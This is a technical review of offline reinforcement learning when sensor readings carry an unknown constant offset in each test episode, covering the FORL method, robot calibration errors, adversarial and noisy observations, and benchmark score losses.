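# Offline Reinforcement Learning under Unannounced Constant Sensor Offsets at Test Time

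## The setting: clean training data and a new constant offset in every test episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without practicing on its own before deployment. The recorded measurements are correct, but after deployment every sensor reading has an error that is constant within each episode and different in the next. The agent is not told how large the error is.

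Suppose a robot crosses a maze using a position sensor that was accurate when engineers recorded the training data. In one test episode, the sensor adds two metres to every northward reading. When the robot is three metres north of the southern wall, the sensor reads five metres. The robot then steers as it should from five metres, which may take it straight into a wall. In the next episode, the sensor is off by a different amount.

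Most of the direct evidence on this setting comes from one study, *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the problem, introduces a benchmark and proposes a method called FORL. Robotics papers from 2025 and 2026 test closely related errors, usually on policies trained by methods other than offline reinforcement learning.

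### Learning a policy from recorded data

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, a distribution of starting states, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the maze robot, s is its position and velocity, a is the push from its motors, T follows from the physics of the motors and walls, and r might be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

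A policy π(a | s) is a rule that assigns to each state a distribution over actions. One run of the task from reset to end is an episode, and its return is the discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). The value function V(s) is the return to expect when starting from s and following the policy. Its companion Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a first. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies

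Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

and many algorithms fit a neural network to this equation and then prefer actions with a high Q. Policy and value function both take the state as their input. If that input is wrong, nothing else in them registers where the robot is.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must find the best policy it can using only a static dataset of transitions (s, a, s′, r) that some other policy collected (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The equation above needs Q values for actions that are not in the dataset, and the learner cannot try those actions to see what happens. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) explains that the maximum selects unrecorded actions whose values the network overestimates, so the policy learns to pursue value that does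 not exist. Common remedies keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or train the network to produce deliberately cautious values.

Unfamiliar states are the other weakness. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result from imitation learning. Suppose every recorded state is labelled with the optimal action, and the trained policy errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Over an episode of H steps, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes is C + H²ε, where C is a constant. If the learner could also collect labels in the states it reaches itself, the bound would fall to C + Hε. The first bound grows with H² because a mistake at any of the H steps may take the agent to states unlike the recorded ones, where the error rate ε no longer holds and the agent may keep erring for the rest of the episode. Ignoring C, the two bounds for H = 200 and ε =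 0.001 are 40 mistakes and 0.2. The first bound is a worst case for policies that copy labelled actions, and Levine and colleagues present it as a warning about offline methods in general.

The remedies act during training. They help keep the robot near recorded states as long as the policy receives the true state, but with an offset the policy receives a wrong one. The robot can be in a corridor that is well covered by the data while the policy receives coordinates inside a wall, for which it has no data. The policy can also receive the coordinates of a different corridor, for which it has plenty of data and a well-learned action that is wrong for the robot's actual position.

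### The formal problem

A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of possible observations O and an observation function, which maps the true state to what the agent reads, either randomly or deterministically. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this function returns the state s itself. When the readings do not determine the state, the agent can at best have a belief, which is a probability distribution over the true state given its readings and actions so far.

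Ada and colleagues train in one ordinary Markov decision process. Every recorded state is the true one, so the offset b is zero throughout. At test time the agent faces an endless sequence of partially observable processes, one for each episode j. States, actions, dynamics, rewards and the distribution of starting states remain those of training. Only the observation function changes, and with it the set of possible readings:

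oₜ = sₜ + bʲ, with bʲ fixed for all steps t of episode j.

The offset bʲ is a vector with one entry per state dimension, so each sensor channel can have its own error. In the maze, only the entries for the two position coordinates are nonzero, and the velocity readings are correct. The formulation includes no random noise. The sequence b¹, b², b³, … may follow any pattern, and the agent's actions do not affect it. Reward still depends on the true state, so a robot earns nothing if its reading matches the goal but it is standing two metres to the south.

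Suppose the robot is at (2, 3) and the offset b is (0, 2), so its sensor reads (2, 5). After the robot moves one metre north to (2, 4), the sensor reads (2, 6). Both readings are wrong, but their difference is correct because b cancels: oₜ₊₁ − oₜ = sₜ₊₁ − sₜ. How much the robot can infer about its position from such differences depends on the maze. A single reading is not enough, because (2, 5) fits infinitely many pairs of state and offset.

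Ada and colleagues draw the starting state uniformly from the state space. If every episode began at the same place, subtracting that place's coordinates from the first reading would give b immediately. Many real machines do start from a fixed place, and for them the problem as stated is harder than it needs to be. In other respects the problem is easier than real ones, because it assumes a constant additive offset. A sensor that reads five per cent too long has an error that grows with distance, which no constant vector can describe. Ada and colleagues name the additive form as the current limitation of their approach.

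### Where constant offsets come from

The clearest physical example is the joint encoder, which measures a robot's joint angle from a zero mark. If the mark is half a degree off, so is every reading. In *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots*, Lu, Lan and colleagues (2026) write the true angles of twelve leg joints as the encoder readings plus a constant correction vector, which is the equation above with the sign of b reversed. The errors add up along the leg, and less than a degree per joint can shift the sole of the foot by centimetres. On two humanoid models, their procedure estimated that existing offsets needed corrections of up to about 1.4° on a single joint, though they had no independent measurement of the mechanical zeros.

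Arms have smaller errors of the same kind. According to figures in *Screw Attention* (2026), the factory model of the Franka arm misplaces the hand by 3.3 to 8.8 millimetres on average, equivalent to joint offsets of roughly 0.2° to 0.4°. The simulated test in that paper has the same structure as the formal problem, with a new constant offset drawn for each joint in every episode. In *A novel step-by-step procedure for the kinematic calibration of robots* (2025), calibration identified joint offsets markedly larger than the corrections to the arm's geometry, which suggests that wrong zero positions caused most of the arm's inaccuracy.

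Such errors matter most when one robot collects the data and another runs the policy. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports a test of a policy on a robot whose joint zeros differed from those of the robot that had collected the demonstrations. All 30 trials failed. The policy was trained by imitation and received camera images as well as joint angles, so the result bears on offline reinforcement learning only by analogy. In both settings, though, the sensor readings are consistent in the training data and shifted when the policy is used.

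None of these robotics papers documents an offset that changes with every run. A misplaced zero normally stays until somebody corrects it. Ada and colleagues give examples of offsets that could change between episodes, but no measurements. Their examples are industrial robots that might apply a new calibration offset to each joint every day, and sensors that deviate until the next scheduled recalibration. These fit the setting well if an episode lasts a working day, but if it lasts a minute, hundreds of episodes would share one offset and the agent's task would be much easier. The offsets in their experiments come from records of electricity demand and exchange rates, rescaled to the range of the robot's state. So there is good evidence that robots have constant offsets, but little evidence of how often those offsets change.

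### What "unannounced" means, and what the agent may find out

"Unannounced" refers to the value of the offset. The agent receives no signal when a new offset begins, is not told its size, and gets no correct measurement during the episode for comparison. The engineers may know that additive offsets occur, and FORL assumes this knowledge. But at training time they do not know what pattern the offsets will follow, so they cannot train the policy on it in advance.

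The difficulty of the task then depends on what other information the agent receives, which differs across published tests. In the main experiments of Ada and colleagues, the offsets of P consecutive episodes stay hidden until the whole block ends, and the agent receives all P before the next block begins. It therefore starts each block with a list of the last C true offsets and receives no new ones during the next P episodes. This could happen if an overhead camera recorded the maze and engineers processed the footage only once a week. The list can be fed to a forecaster, a time-series model that predicts coming offsets from past ones, and the forecast is useful to the extent that the sequence has a pattern.

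Without the camera, the agent never sees the true past offsets. It has only the readings and actions from this episode and earlier ones. It can still keep a history of offsets, but the entries are its own estimates, errors included. Ada and colleagues test this case separately. Scores from the two cases are not comparable because the agent with the camera has extra information from the delayed list of past offsets.

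A third possibility is that the robot can run a calibration routine before the task starts. In the simplest version, the robot moves to a known state s*, takes a reading o, and computes the offset b = o − s*. The maze robot, for example, could drive against a docking post with surveyed coordinates. Without noise, one reading gives the offset in every dimension where the reference is known. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends doing this kind of check before any deployment by comparing the joint readings at a standard pose and compensating each joint's zero separately.

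When no known pose is available, calibration can use a physical constraint instead. Lu and colleagues have a humanoid move through four stances while keeping both feet planted. Because the feet don't move relative to each other, the distance and angle computed between them from the joint readings should stay constant. The procedure searches for the offsets that keep these computed values constant. It needs only the joint encoders and a motion sensor in the pelvis.

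The automated calibration procedure in *A novel step-by-step procedure for the kinematic calibration of robots* took about 45 minutes, which is reasonable once a month but far too long before every ten-minute run. If the offset is new in each episode, the routine has to be short enough to repeat every time.

### How a diffusion model draws samples

Without calibration, the agent has only a belief, which can have several separate peaks. A robot that has just bumped into a wall may be next to any of several walls, and the average of those positions may be somewhere it cannot be. Ada and colleagues therefore represent the belief with a conditional diffusion model, a neural network that generates random samples from a distribution learned from examples, given side information c. Training mixes a real example z₀ with Gaussian noise ε at one of N strengths: zₙ = √ᾱₙ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε. Here ᾱₙ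 is the product of n factors α₁, …, αₙ, each between 0 and 1, so it shrinks as n grows, and z_N is almost pure noise. The network receives zₙ, n and c and outputs ε̂, an estimate of ε. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two.

Sampling starts from pure Gaussian noise z_N and works backwards from n = N to n = 1 by the rule zₙ₋₁ = (1/√αₙ) · [zₙ − (1 − αₙ)/√(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε̂(zₙ, c, n)] + √(1 − αₙ) · ε, with fresh noise ε at every step except the last. Each step removes part of the estimated noise, and all but the last add a little randomness back. Different random draws can end at different peaks, so a batch of samples spreads over the plausible answers rather than averaging them. The side information c enters through ε̂ at every step, so the same starting noise leads to a different sample when c changes. In FORL, c is the action-effect sequence, which pairs recent actions with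 the changes in the readings that followed them, and each finished sample is a candidate state, a guess at where the robot might really be. Ada and colleagues use 10 or 20 steps and draw 50 candidates at a time. The policy in most of their experiments is also a diffusion model, with the state as side information and an action as the sample.

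## How a constant offset differs from random noise and from adversarial perturbation

Engineers who prepare a policy for bad sensor readings usually assume either that the errors are random and independent from one reading to the next, or that an adversary picks the most harmful error within a small range. A constant offset fits neither assumption well. It can be no larger than ordinary noise and still ruin an episode, because it pushes every decision in the same direction.

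### Averaging, differencing and feedback

Suppose the maze robot stands still and averages 100 readings of its northward position. If each reading contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1 metres. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset of 1 metre. When both are present, the root-mean-square error of an average over n readings is √(b² + σ²/n), where b is the offset and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More readings shrink only the second term. With b = σ = 1 metre, the error falls from 1.41 metres for one reading to 1.005 metres for 100, and it never falls below 1 metre.

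Subtracting one reading from the next removes the offset but combines two separate noise errors, which together have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41 metres. An agent that relies on changes in its readings therefore copes well with an offset but badly with noise. This is one reason it matters that the formal problem contains no random noise. Ada and colleagues argue that standard state estimators, which are designed for random or smoothly varying errors, cannot reliably identify an offset that persists for a whole episode.

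A policy without memory cannot average anything, yet noise usually harms it less too. Imagine a robot on a straight track that tries to stop at position 0. At each step it moves a fraction k = 0.2 of the way towards where it takes the goal to be, so its position follows

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − k(sₜ + eₜ),

where eₜ is the sensor error. If the error is always 1 metre, the robot comes to rest where its sensor reads zero, which is 1 metre short of the goal. If the error is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the robot hovers around the goal with a standard deviation of √(k/(2 − k)) ≈ 0.33 metres. The robot responds slowly enough for successive errors to cancel in part, so its own motion does some of the averaging.

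An adversary who can choose any error up to 1 metre at every step cannot hold this robot more than 1 metre from the goal in the long run, and reaches that limit by choosing the same error every time. The constant offset is therefore the worst attack of its size on this track. Past readings do not reveal the offset either, because they settle at zero just as they would with a perfect sensor and a robot parked at the goal. The robot could distinguish the two cases only by using something that depends on its true position, such as a wall at the end of the track.

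### The state-adversarial setting

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the adversarial case its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process an adversary ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of permitted readings. At every step the adversary looks at the true state and hands the agent a reading ν(s) from B(s). The agent acts on that reading, while the environment moves on from the true state. In the experiments, B(s) is a ball of radius ε,

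B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε },

which means that no single coordinate of the reading may be wrong by more than ε. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, still use the same kind of ball, so the definition has lasted.

The adversary's rule is fixed in the original analysis, but the error can change at every step because the state does. A constant offset is the special case ν(s) = s + b, in which the error is b at every state. Ignoring the edges, an adversary that must shift each reading one cell north, south, east or west in a 100-cell grid has 4¹⁰⁰ possible rules, only four of which are constant offsets.

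A worst-case guarantee over the ball covers these four and all the others. Let Ṽ(s) be the lowest return that any permitted adversary can force on a given policy from state s. If no coordinate of b exceeds ε in magnitude, the offset is one of the permitted adversaries, so the return under the offset is at least Ṽ(s). The guarantee requires no forecast of b and no inference during the episode, but the ball must be large enough to contain every offset it is meant to cover. For offsets of up to two metres in either direction along both axes, ε has to be two metres. A reading of (2, 5) could then come from anywhere in a square four metres wide, and the policy needs an action that is acceptable throughout the square. Often no such action exists, because the square can include both sides of a wall and the right move depends on which side the agent is on.

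A theorem by Zhang and colleagues gives a sense of how cautious such a policy might have to be. It bounds the return that the strongest adversary can take away:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D.

Here R is the largest possible absolute value of the reward, γ is the discount factor, and D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at a state and at any permitted reading of that state. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 · R · D. Returns lie between −100R and 100R, so an adversary can reduce the return by at most 200R, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01.

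With a ball of two metres, this condition means that the policy's action distributions at any two positions two metres apart may differ by at most 0.01. Ten such steps span a twenty-metre maze, so the distributions at opposite ends could differ by at most 0.1, and the policy could hardly steer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy may be safer than the bound indicates. It still shows why guarantees of this kind suit small errors.

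Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate a more sensible kind of caution with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. An agent may prefer the narrow bridge when it can see clearly, but the wide one may be better in heavy fog. If the uncertainty comes from a constant offset, the agent could start cautiously, work out the offset on the way, and still use the narrow bridge. An agent that must be guaranteed against a new error at every step can't rely on this strategy, because the error it finds at one step may not apply at the next.

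### What the tests of random and adversarial errors show

Sensor errors with the same size limit can have very different effects. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to choose the most damaging readings and compared its effect with that of uniform random noise under the same size limit. They tested both on simulated walking robots trained with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. A four-legged robot called Ant earned an average reward of 5,687 without errors, 5,261 with random noise and −872 with the learned adversary. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the figures were 7,117, 5,486 and −660. The rewards were negative because the adversary made the robots move backwards.

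The study did not test constant offsets. Its results show only that the pattern of the errors can matter far more than their size, and that a good score under random noise is weak evidence of good performance under any other kind of error.

In the same experiments, one defence penalized a policy during training if its actions changed when the reading moved within the ball. It raised HalfCheetah's reward under the strongest attack from −660 to 3,028, but cut its reward without any attack from 7,117 to 3,632. In the 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, however, the same type of penalty improved a simulated humanoid's reward without attacks, from about 5,271 to between 6,400 and 6,624. So robustness does not always reduce performance when the ball is small. The radius was 0.15 for HalfCheetah and 0.075 for the humanoid, and neither result shows how a ball wide enough for a large offset would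 affect reward without attacks.

### Errors that persist from one step to the next

Some researchers have objected that real disturbances rarely reverse from one moment to the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind, which does not blow hard from one side at one step and from the opposite side at the next. They argue that a policy which guards against such reversals may become overly conservative. Their alternative keeps the limit ε on the size of each error and adds a limit on how much the error can change in one step:

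‖eₜ₊₁ − eₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

If ε̄ exceeds 2ε, the extra limit has no effect on the adversary. If ε̄ is zero, the error cannot change, which makes it a constant offset. Liang and colleagues measured what happens for values of ε̄ between these two cases.

The attacked policy had been among the best at withstanding unconstrained errors. The attack worked best with ε̄ at 0.02 and weakened as the limit was relaxed. In the illustrations, the same type of policy kept its balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side when the errors kept pushing one way. An unrestricted adversary can use any attack available to a restricted one, so its best possible attack must be at least as strong. The result instead shows that the learned adversaries found damaging attacks more easily when they searched among slowly changing errors. A robustness test that uses an unconstrained attack can therefore miss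 a weakness to persistent errors.

Liang and colleagues also report that attacks weaken when ε̄ is close to zero. For walking robots and small errors, a slowly drifting error was therefore worse than a constant one, unlike on the straight track above. A constant offset instead does damage through its size, which the formal problem does not limit to the small ε of these experiments.

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, which examines how wrong a sensor model can be before a policy's return falls below a set threshold. Calibration drift is one of their motivating examples. They call a deviation "sticky" if it depends only on the state and action and is the same at every time step, and "non-sticky" if it can also depend on the history. A constant offset is sticky. Because non-sticky deviations include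 all sticky ones, a policy that tolerates non-sticky deviations of a given size also tolerates sticky deviations of that size, and perhaps larger ones.

The more restricted problem, in which deviations are sticky, is harder to analyse. The algorithm by Kraske and colleagues takes polynomial time for non-sticky deviations and, in the worst case, exponential time for sticky ones. It is possible to build the worst non-sticky deviation one decision at a time. With a sticky deviation, the choice made for a state at one step binds every later visit to that state, so the choices cannot be optimised separately. Their deviations alter the probabilities of a finite set of observations rather than adding a vector to a continuous reading, so the algorithms would need adapting before anyone could use them on the maze robot. Still, the result helps explain why one might settle for a guarantee that ignores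 constancy, since it can take much less time to compute.

The benefit of remembering past readings also depends on the type of error. Zhang and colleagues prove in the 2021 study that if the adversary's rule is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process. They demonstrate this in a small grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary can shift each reading to a neighbouring cell. A policy that reaches the target easily when its readings are correct repeatedly runs into a trap under this adversary. A policy with eight internal memory states avoids nearly all the harm, but it was computed using the adversary's exact rule. In the offset setting, the agent knows the form of the rule, o = s + b, but has to work out b.

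| | Random noise | Constant offset | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Varies from reading to reading | The same in every reading of an episode, with no limit in the formal problem | At most ε in each coordinate |
| Dependence on the state | None, in the usual model | None | Any, within the ball |
| Correlation over time | None, if independent | Complete within an episode | Whatever does most harm |
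| What history can do | Averaging reduces the error | Averaging does nothing, but changes in the readings are correct and can sometimes reveal the offset | Helps if the adversary's rule is fixed and known |

### Why a policy follows a persistent offset

A natural defence is to train the policy on noisy readings, in the hope that it will learn not to rely on them too heavily. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, tested whether this reduced reliance protects against a persistent offset. The policies learned by imitation, copying recorded human actions without using rewards. The measured position of the object to be grasped was wrong, while the robot's measurements of its own arm were correct.

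Noise-trained policies do learn to discount the reading. In the demonstrations, a person steers the arm towards the object, so the position of the arm carries information about where the object is. Malili calls this second source of information an anchor. A policy that combines the two sources according to their reliability responds to a change in the reading with only a fraction of its full response,

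α = v/(v + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in training and v is the variance of the anchor's error. On one of the tasks, policies trained with 12 millimetres of noise behaved as if the anchor were accurate to about 6.5 millimetres. That gives α = 42/(42 + 144) ≈ 0.23. If the reading moves by 10 millimetres while the arm stays where it is, such a policy shifts its estimate of the object's position by only 2.3 millimetres.

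This apparent protection was measured in open loop, where the experimenter changes the reading and holds the arm at a recorded position. In closed loop, the policy moves the arm itself. Malili compares two episodes that start with the arm in the same pose. In one, a can stands at position w and the sensor reports w + b. In the other, the can stands at w + b and the sensor is correct. The policy receives the same input in both, so it chooses the same action (given the same random draws, if it uses any). The arm then moves in the same way, and the inputs continue to match until the gripper touches something. No policy can therefore distinguish a persistent offset from a displaced object before contact. A policy that is good at finding displaced cans will reach for the wrong place when the sensor is offset, however little the changed reading affected its actions in the open-loop test.

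The anchor fails because it is no longer independent of the offset. The arm pointed to the can's true position in the demonstrations, but in deployment it points to where the policy has moved it using offset readings. As a simplified example, suppose α is 0.25 and the anchor moves to the policy's latest estimate after each update. Each update then closes a quarter of the remaining gap between the estimate and the offset reading. After eight updates the gap is about 10 per cent of its original size (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10), so the estimate has shifted by about 90 per cent of the offset.

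Malili tested the argument on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg (Square) and moving a can (Can), with 200 human demonstrations for each. Malili trained a diffusion policy and a plain feedforward network, both of which predicted short sequences of actions, on clean object positions and on positions with independent Gaussian noise of about 6, 12 or 24 millimetres. Two random seeds per configuration gave 24 noise-trained policies. Malili wrote down the predictions and decision rules for each test before collecting its data.

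The closed-loop test added a persistent offset of 10 millimetres in either direction along each axis on which the object's starting position varied. Malili then measured how far the offset moved the point where the gripper first tried to close, relative to the shift for a policy trained on clean readings. A value of 1 means the policy followed the offset as fully as the clean policy did. A value near α would mean the open-loop protection still held in closed loop.

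Fifteen of the 24 policies performed the task well enough, and had an α far enough below 1, for the two outcomes to be distinguishable. None kept its open-loop protection. Eight followed the offset fully by the preregistered criterion, which required a value that was at least 0.80 and more than halfway from α to 1. The other seven followed it partly. Malili had predicted that all would follow it fully, and therefore recorded the verdict as mixed. The evidence is weaker for one of the seven, a diffusion policy, because its confidence interval reached down to α.

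A policy that follows an offset only partly is not necessarily partly protected against it. In a check that was not preregistered, Malili moved the real object by 10 millimetres and gave the feedforward networks correct readings. Their aim shifted almost exactly as much as it had under the false offset, with a correlation of 0.94 across 16 policies. The three feedforward policies that had followed the offset only partly also followed the real object only 60 to 81 per cent of the way, so they responded too weakly to any change in the object's position, true or false. Malili did not run this check on the diffusion policies, so some of those may have been partly protected.

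Noise training also made diffusion policies less successful on the can task when readings were perfect. They succeeded in every trial after clean training, but in 88, 65 and 22 per cent of trials after training with 6, 12 and 24 millimetres of noise. Under a larger persistent offset of 20 or 40 millimetres, depending on the task, noise training raised success by at most 20 percentage points over clean training, and in some cases not at all. The feedforward network discounted the reading by a similar amount whether training noise stayed constant within each demonstration (α = 0.66) or changed at every step (α = 0.60). That network receives one reading at a time, so it has no information about whether the error persists.

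The experiments took place in simulation, with synthetic noise and directly measured coordinates instead of camera images. They used only two seeds per configuration and measured each policy's success rate over 30 to 60 episodes. The numbers come from imitation learning and may not carry over to policies trained by offline reinforcement learning. The argument about the two episodes is more general because it depends only on the inputs being identical, however the policy was trained. It also applies to the maze robot. In open space, where a push has the same effect everywhere, a robot at s with offset b receives the same readings as a robot at s + b with a perfect sensor, until one of them hits a wall.

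### Noise and offsets in the same test

Few studies expose the same policy to both random noise and a constant offset. Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, where a robotic hand joins two objects it is already holding, such as a marker and its cap. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to train network policies with memory, which took the hand's joint angles and the estimated positions of the two objects as input. During training, they added Gaussian noise to the position estimates, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per axis, and redrew it at every step.

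At test time, Pei and colleagues either increased the Gaussian noise or kept it at a baseline level and added a shift that stayed constant throughout the episode. They mention misaligned coordinate frames and camera calibration errors as practical causes of such a shift. On the marker task, the policy earned a reward of 963.7 with noise of 3 centimetres and 670.9 with a constant shift of 3 centimetres, about 30 per cent less. A policy that received only joint angles earned 338.0, so shifted object positions were still better than none. On a second task, inserting the plunger of a syringe, the policy with larger shifts did worse than one that had never received the objects' positions.

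The difference in size between the two errors is too small to explain the gap. If 3 centimetres is the total length of the shift, the random errors were larger, since noise of 3 centimetres on each of three axes has a root-mean-square length of 5.2 centimetres. If the shift is 3 centimetres on each axis, combining it with the baseline noise of 1 centimetre gives about 3.2 centimetres per axis, against 3.0 for the 3-centimetre noise alone.

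Familiarity with random noise is harder to rule out as an explanation. The policies had encountered noise throughout training, though at a lower level, but had never encountered a constant shift in the position estimates. The comparison by Pei and colleagues therefore shows that robustness to noise carries over only partly to offsets, but not how well the same network would have done if its training had included offsets.

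A test on a real arm is consistent with this. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026) reports success rates for inserting a peg, fitting a gear and fitting a nut, with 30 trials per task at each offset level. The offset varied between trials, and each level was defined by its standard deviation. A policy trained with added noise, and without cameras, succeeded in 88.9 per cent of trials with no offset, 85.6 per cent at a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, 68.9 per cent at 2.5 millimetres and 34.4 per cent at 5 millimetres. The offsets also displaced the frame for the robot's actions, so they were not purely sensor errors. The success rate of a second policy, trained to use vision and force, fell only from 92.2 to 83.3 per cent over the same range. Vision and force gave that policy other evidence of where the parts were, which noise training alone does not supply.

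## How much performance uncorrected policies lose

To test FORL, Ada and colleagues built a benchmark from standard simulated tasks and measured how ordinary policies performed on it with uncorrected sensor readings. On most tasks that allow a comparison with clean readings, these policies lost more than four fifths of their advantage over random actions.

### Tasks and offsets

Six of the eight tasks come from *D4RL* (2020), a collection of datasets and simulated tasks for offline reinforcement learning. *Minari* (2026) reports that D4RL is still the default benchmark, although it depends on software that nobody maintains any more. In the two maze2d tasks, medium and large, a ball has to move through a maze to a fixed goal. Three ant-maze tasks replace the ball with a four-legged walking robot, the ant, and two of them use the same layouts as the maze2d tasks. In the kitchen task, a robot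 arm handles kitchen objects. The other two tasks come from OGBench, a newer collection. In one, a robot arm moves a cube, and in the other, an ant crosses a large maze.

The offsets come from five sets of time series. One set holds half-hourly electricity demand in Australian states, three are versions of the same records of customers' electricity use, and one holds daily exchange rates. Each value in a series becomes the offset for one episode, after two rescaling steps. Ada and colleagues first compute

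x′ = (x − mean) / (maximum − minimum),

taking the mean, maximum and minimum from the part of the series that is known before the test. They then scale x′ to the range of the state. In the mazes, this is the range found in the training data. For the robot arms, it is the range of starting states at test time.

Suppose a series has a mean of 60, a minimum of 40 and a maximum of 90. Then 90 becomes (90 − 60)/50 = 0.6, and 40 becomes −0.4. If the recorded positions span 10 metres, multiplying by that span gives offsets of 6 metres and −4 metres. In one test on maze2d-large, the distance between the true state and the reading averaged 5.5 units and ranged from 2.3 to 11.3. For comparison, *AdaptDiffuser* (2023) uses a trip from (1, 1) to (6, 6) as a hard example in the medium maze, a straight-line distance of about 7 units.

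Most tasks have offsets in two state dimensions, each with its own series. These dimensions are the position coordinates in the mazes and the angles of the base and shoulder joints in the kitchen. The cube task has offsets in 17 dimensions, which cover the arm's joint positions and velocities and its gripper's position and rotation. Ada and colleagues reduced the offsets to a quarter for the cube and to half for the OGBench ant. The scores are averages over five random seeds.

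### Scores with and without offsets

For the D4RL tasks, the main policy is Diffusion Q-learning, which Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It is a diffusion model, and its training minimizes

L = L_imitation − λ · E[Q(s, a)],

where L_imitation measures how poorly the model reproduces the recorded actions, and λ sets how strongly training favours actions with a high Q. Ada and colleagues also tested two other common methods on some of the tasks. TD3+BC combines the same two aims in a simpler network that outputs a single action for each state. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never estimates the value of unrecorded actions. It imitates the recorded ones and gives more weight to those that did better than expected. For the OGBench tasks, the policy is Flow Q-learning, which again combines imitation with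 high Q values. All four choose an action from the current reading alone.

Ada and colleagues show clean scores only in graphs, so the losses below are calculated against clean scores from other studies of the same policies. For Diffusion Q-learning, the maze scores come from *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) and the kitchen score from *Diffusion Policies creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) supplies the scores for the default versions of the OGBench tasks, which Ada and colleagues also used. For IQL, the maze2d scores come from *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the ant-maze score from *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026).

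| Task | Policy | Clean score | Score with offsets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | Diffusion Q-learning | 152.0 | 10.0 | 93% |
| maze2d-large | Diffusion Q-learning | 186.8 | 3.5 | 98% |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | Diffusion Q-learning | 82.6 | 18.9 | 77% |
| antmaze-large-diverse | Diffusion Q-learning | 70.6 | 6.0 | 92% |
| kitchen-complete | Diffusion Q-learning | 84.0 | 13.8 | 84% |
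| cube-single-play | Flow Q-learning | 97 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| antmaze-large-navigate | Flow Q-learning | 80 | 12.0 | 85% |
| maze2d-medium | IQL | 34.9 | 9.6 | 72% |
| maze2d-large | IQL | 58.6 | 2.9 | 95% |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | IQL | 70.0 | 8.0 | 89% |

A random policy has a normalised score of 0, so the last column gives the share of the policy's advantage over random actions that the offsets remove. On the smallest ant maze, which is not in the table, Diffusion Q-learning averaged 16.1 with offsets and IQL averaged 15.9. TD3+BC averaged 8.3 on maze2d-medium and 3.0 on maze2d-large.

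Policies that score higher with clean readings usually lose most of that advantage under sensor offsets. On maze2d-medium, Diffusion Q-learning scores more than four times as high as IQL with correct readings, but the two score nearly the same with offsets. Diffusion Q-learning does keep a clear lead on the medium ant maze. A policy trained to tolerate noise also did much better than the others on maze2d-medium, though not on maze2d-large.

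The choice of series often matters more than the choice among the three standard policies. Diffusion Q-learning scored 30.2 on maze2d-medium with the Australian electricity series and −2.3 with one of the other electricity sets. TD3+BC and IQL also had their best scores on both maze2d tasks with the Australian series.

The percentages are approximate because the clean scores come from different experiments. For Diffusion Q-learning on antmaze-large-diverse, the table uses a clean score of 70.6, but Wang and colleagues originally reported 56.6, which would reduce the loss from 92 to 89 per cent. Differences between dataset versions probably explain little of the gap between the two scores, since *Value Memory Graph* (2022) notes that different versions of the D4RL datasets contain the same transitions.

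The IQL result on maze2d-medium needs more caution because IQL scored 39.5 with the Australian series, above its published clean score of 34.9. Either the two evaluations differ or this series happened to help. In the kitchen comparison, some of the loss may come from unfamiliar starting positions, because Ada and colleagues widened the range of starting joint angles.

Several scores with offsets are negative. The formula in *Value Memory Graph* shows how this can happen:

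score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

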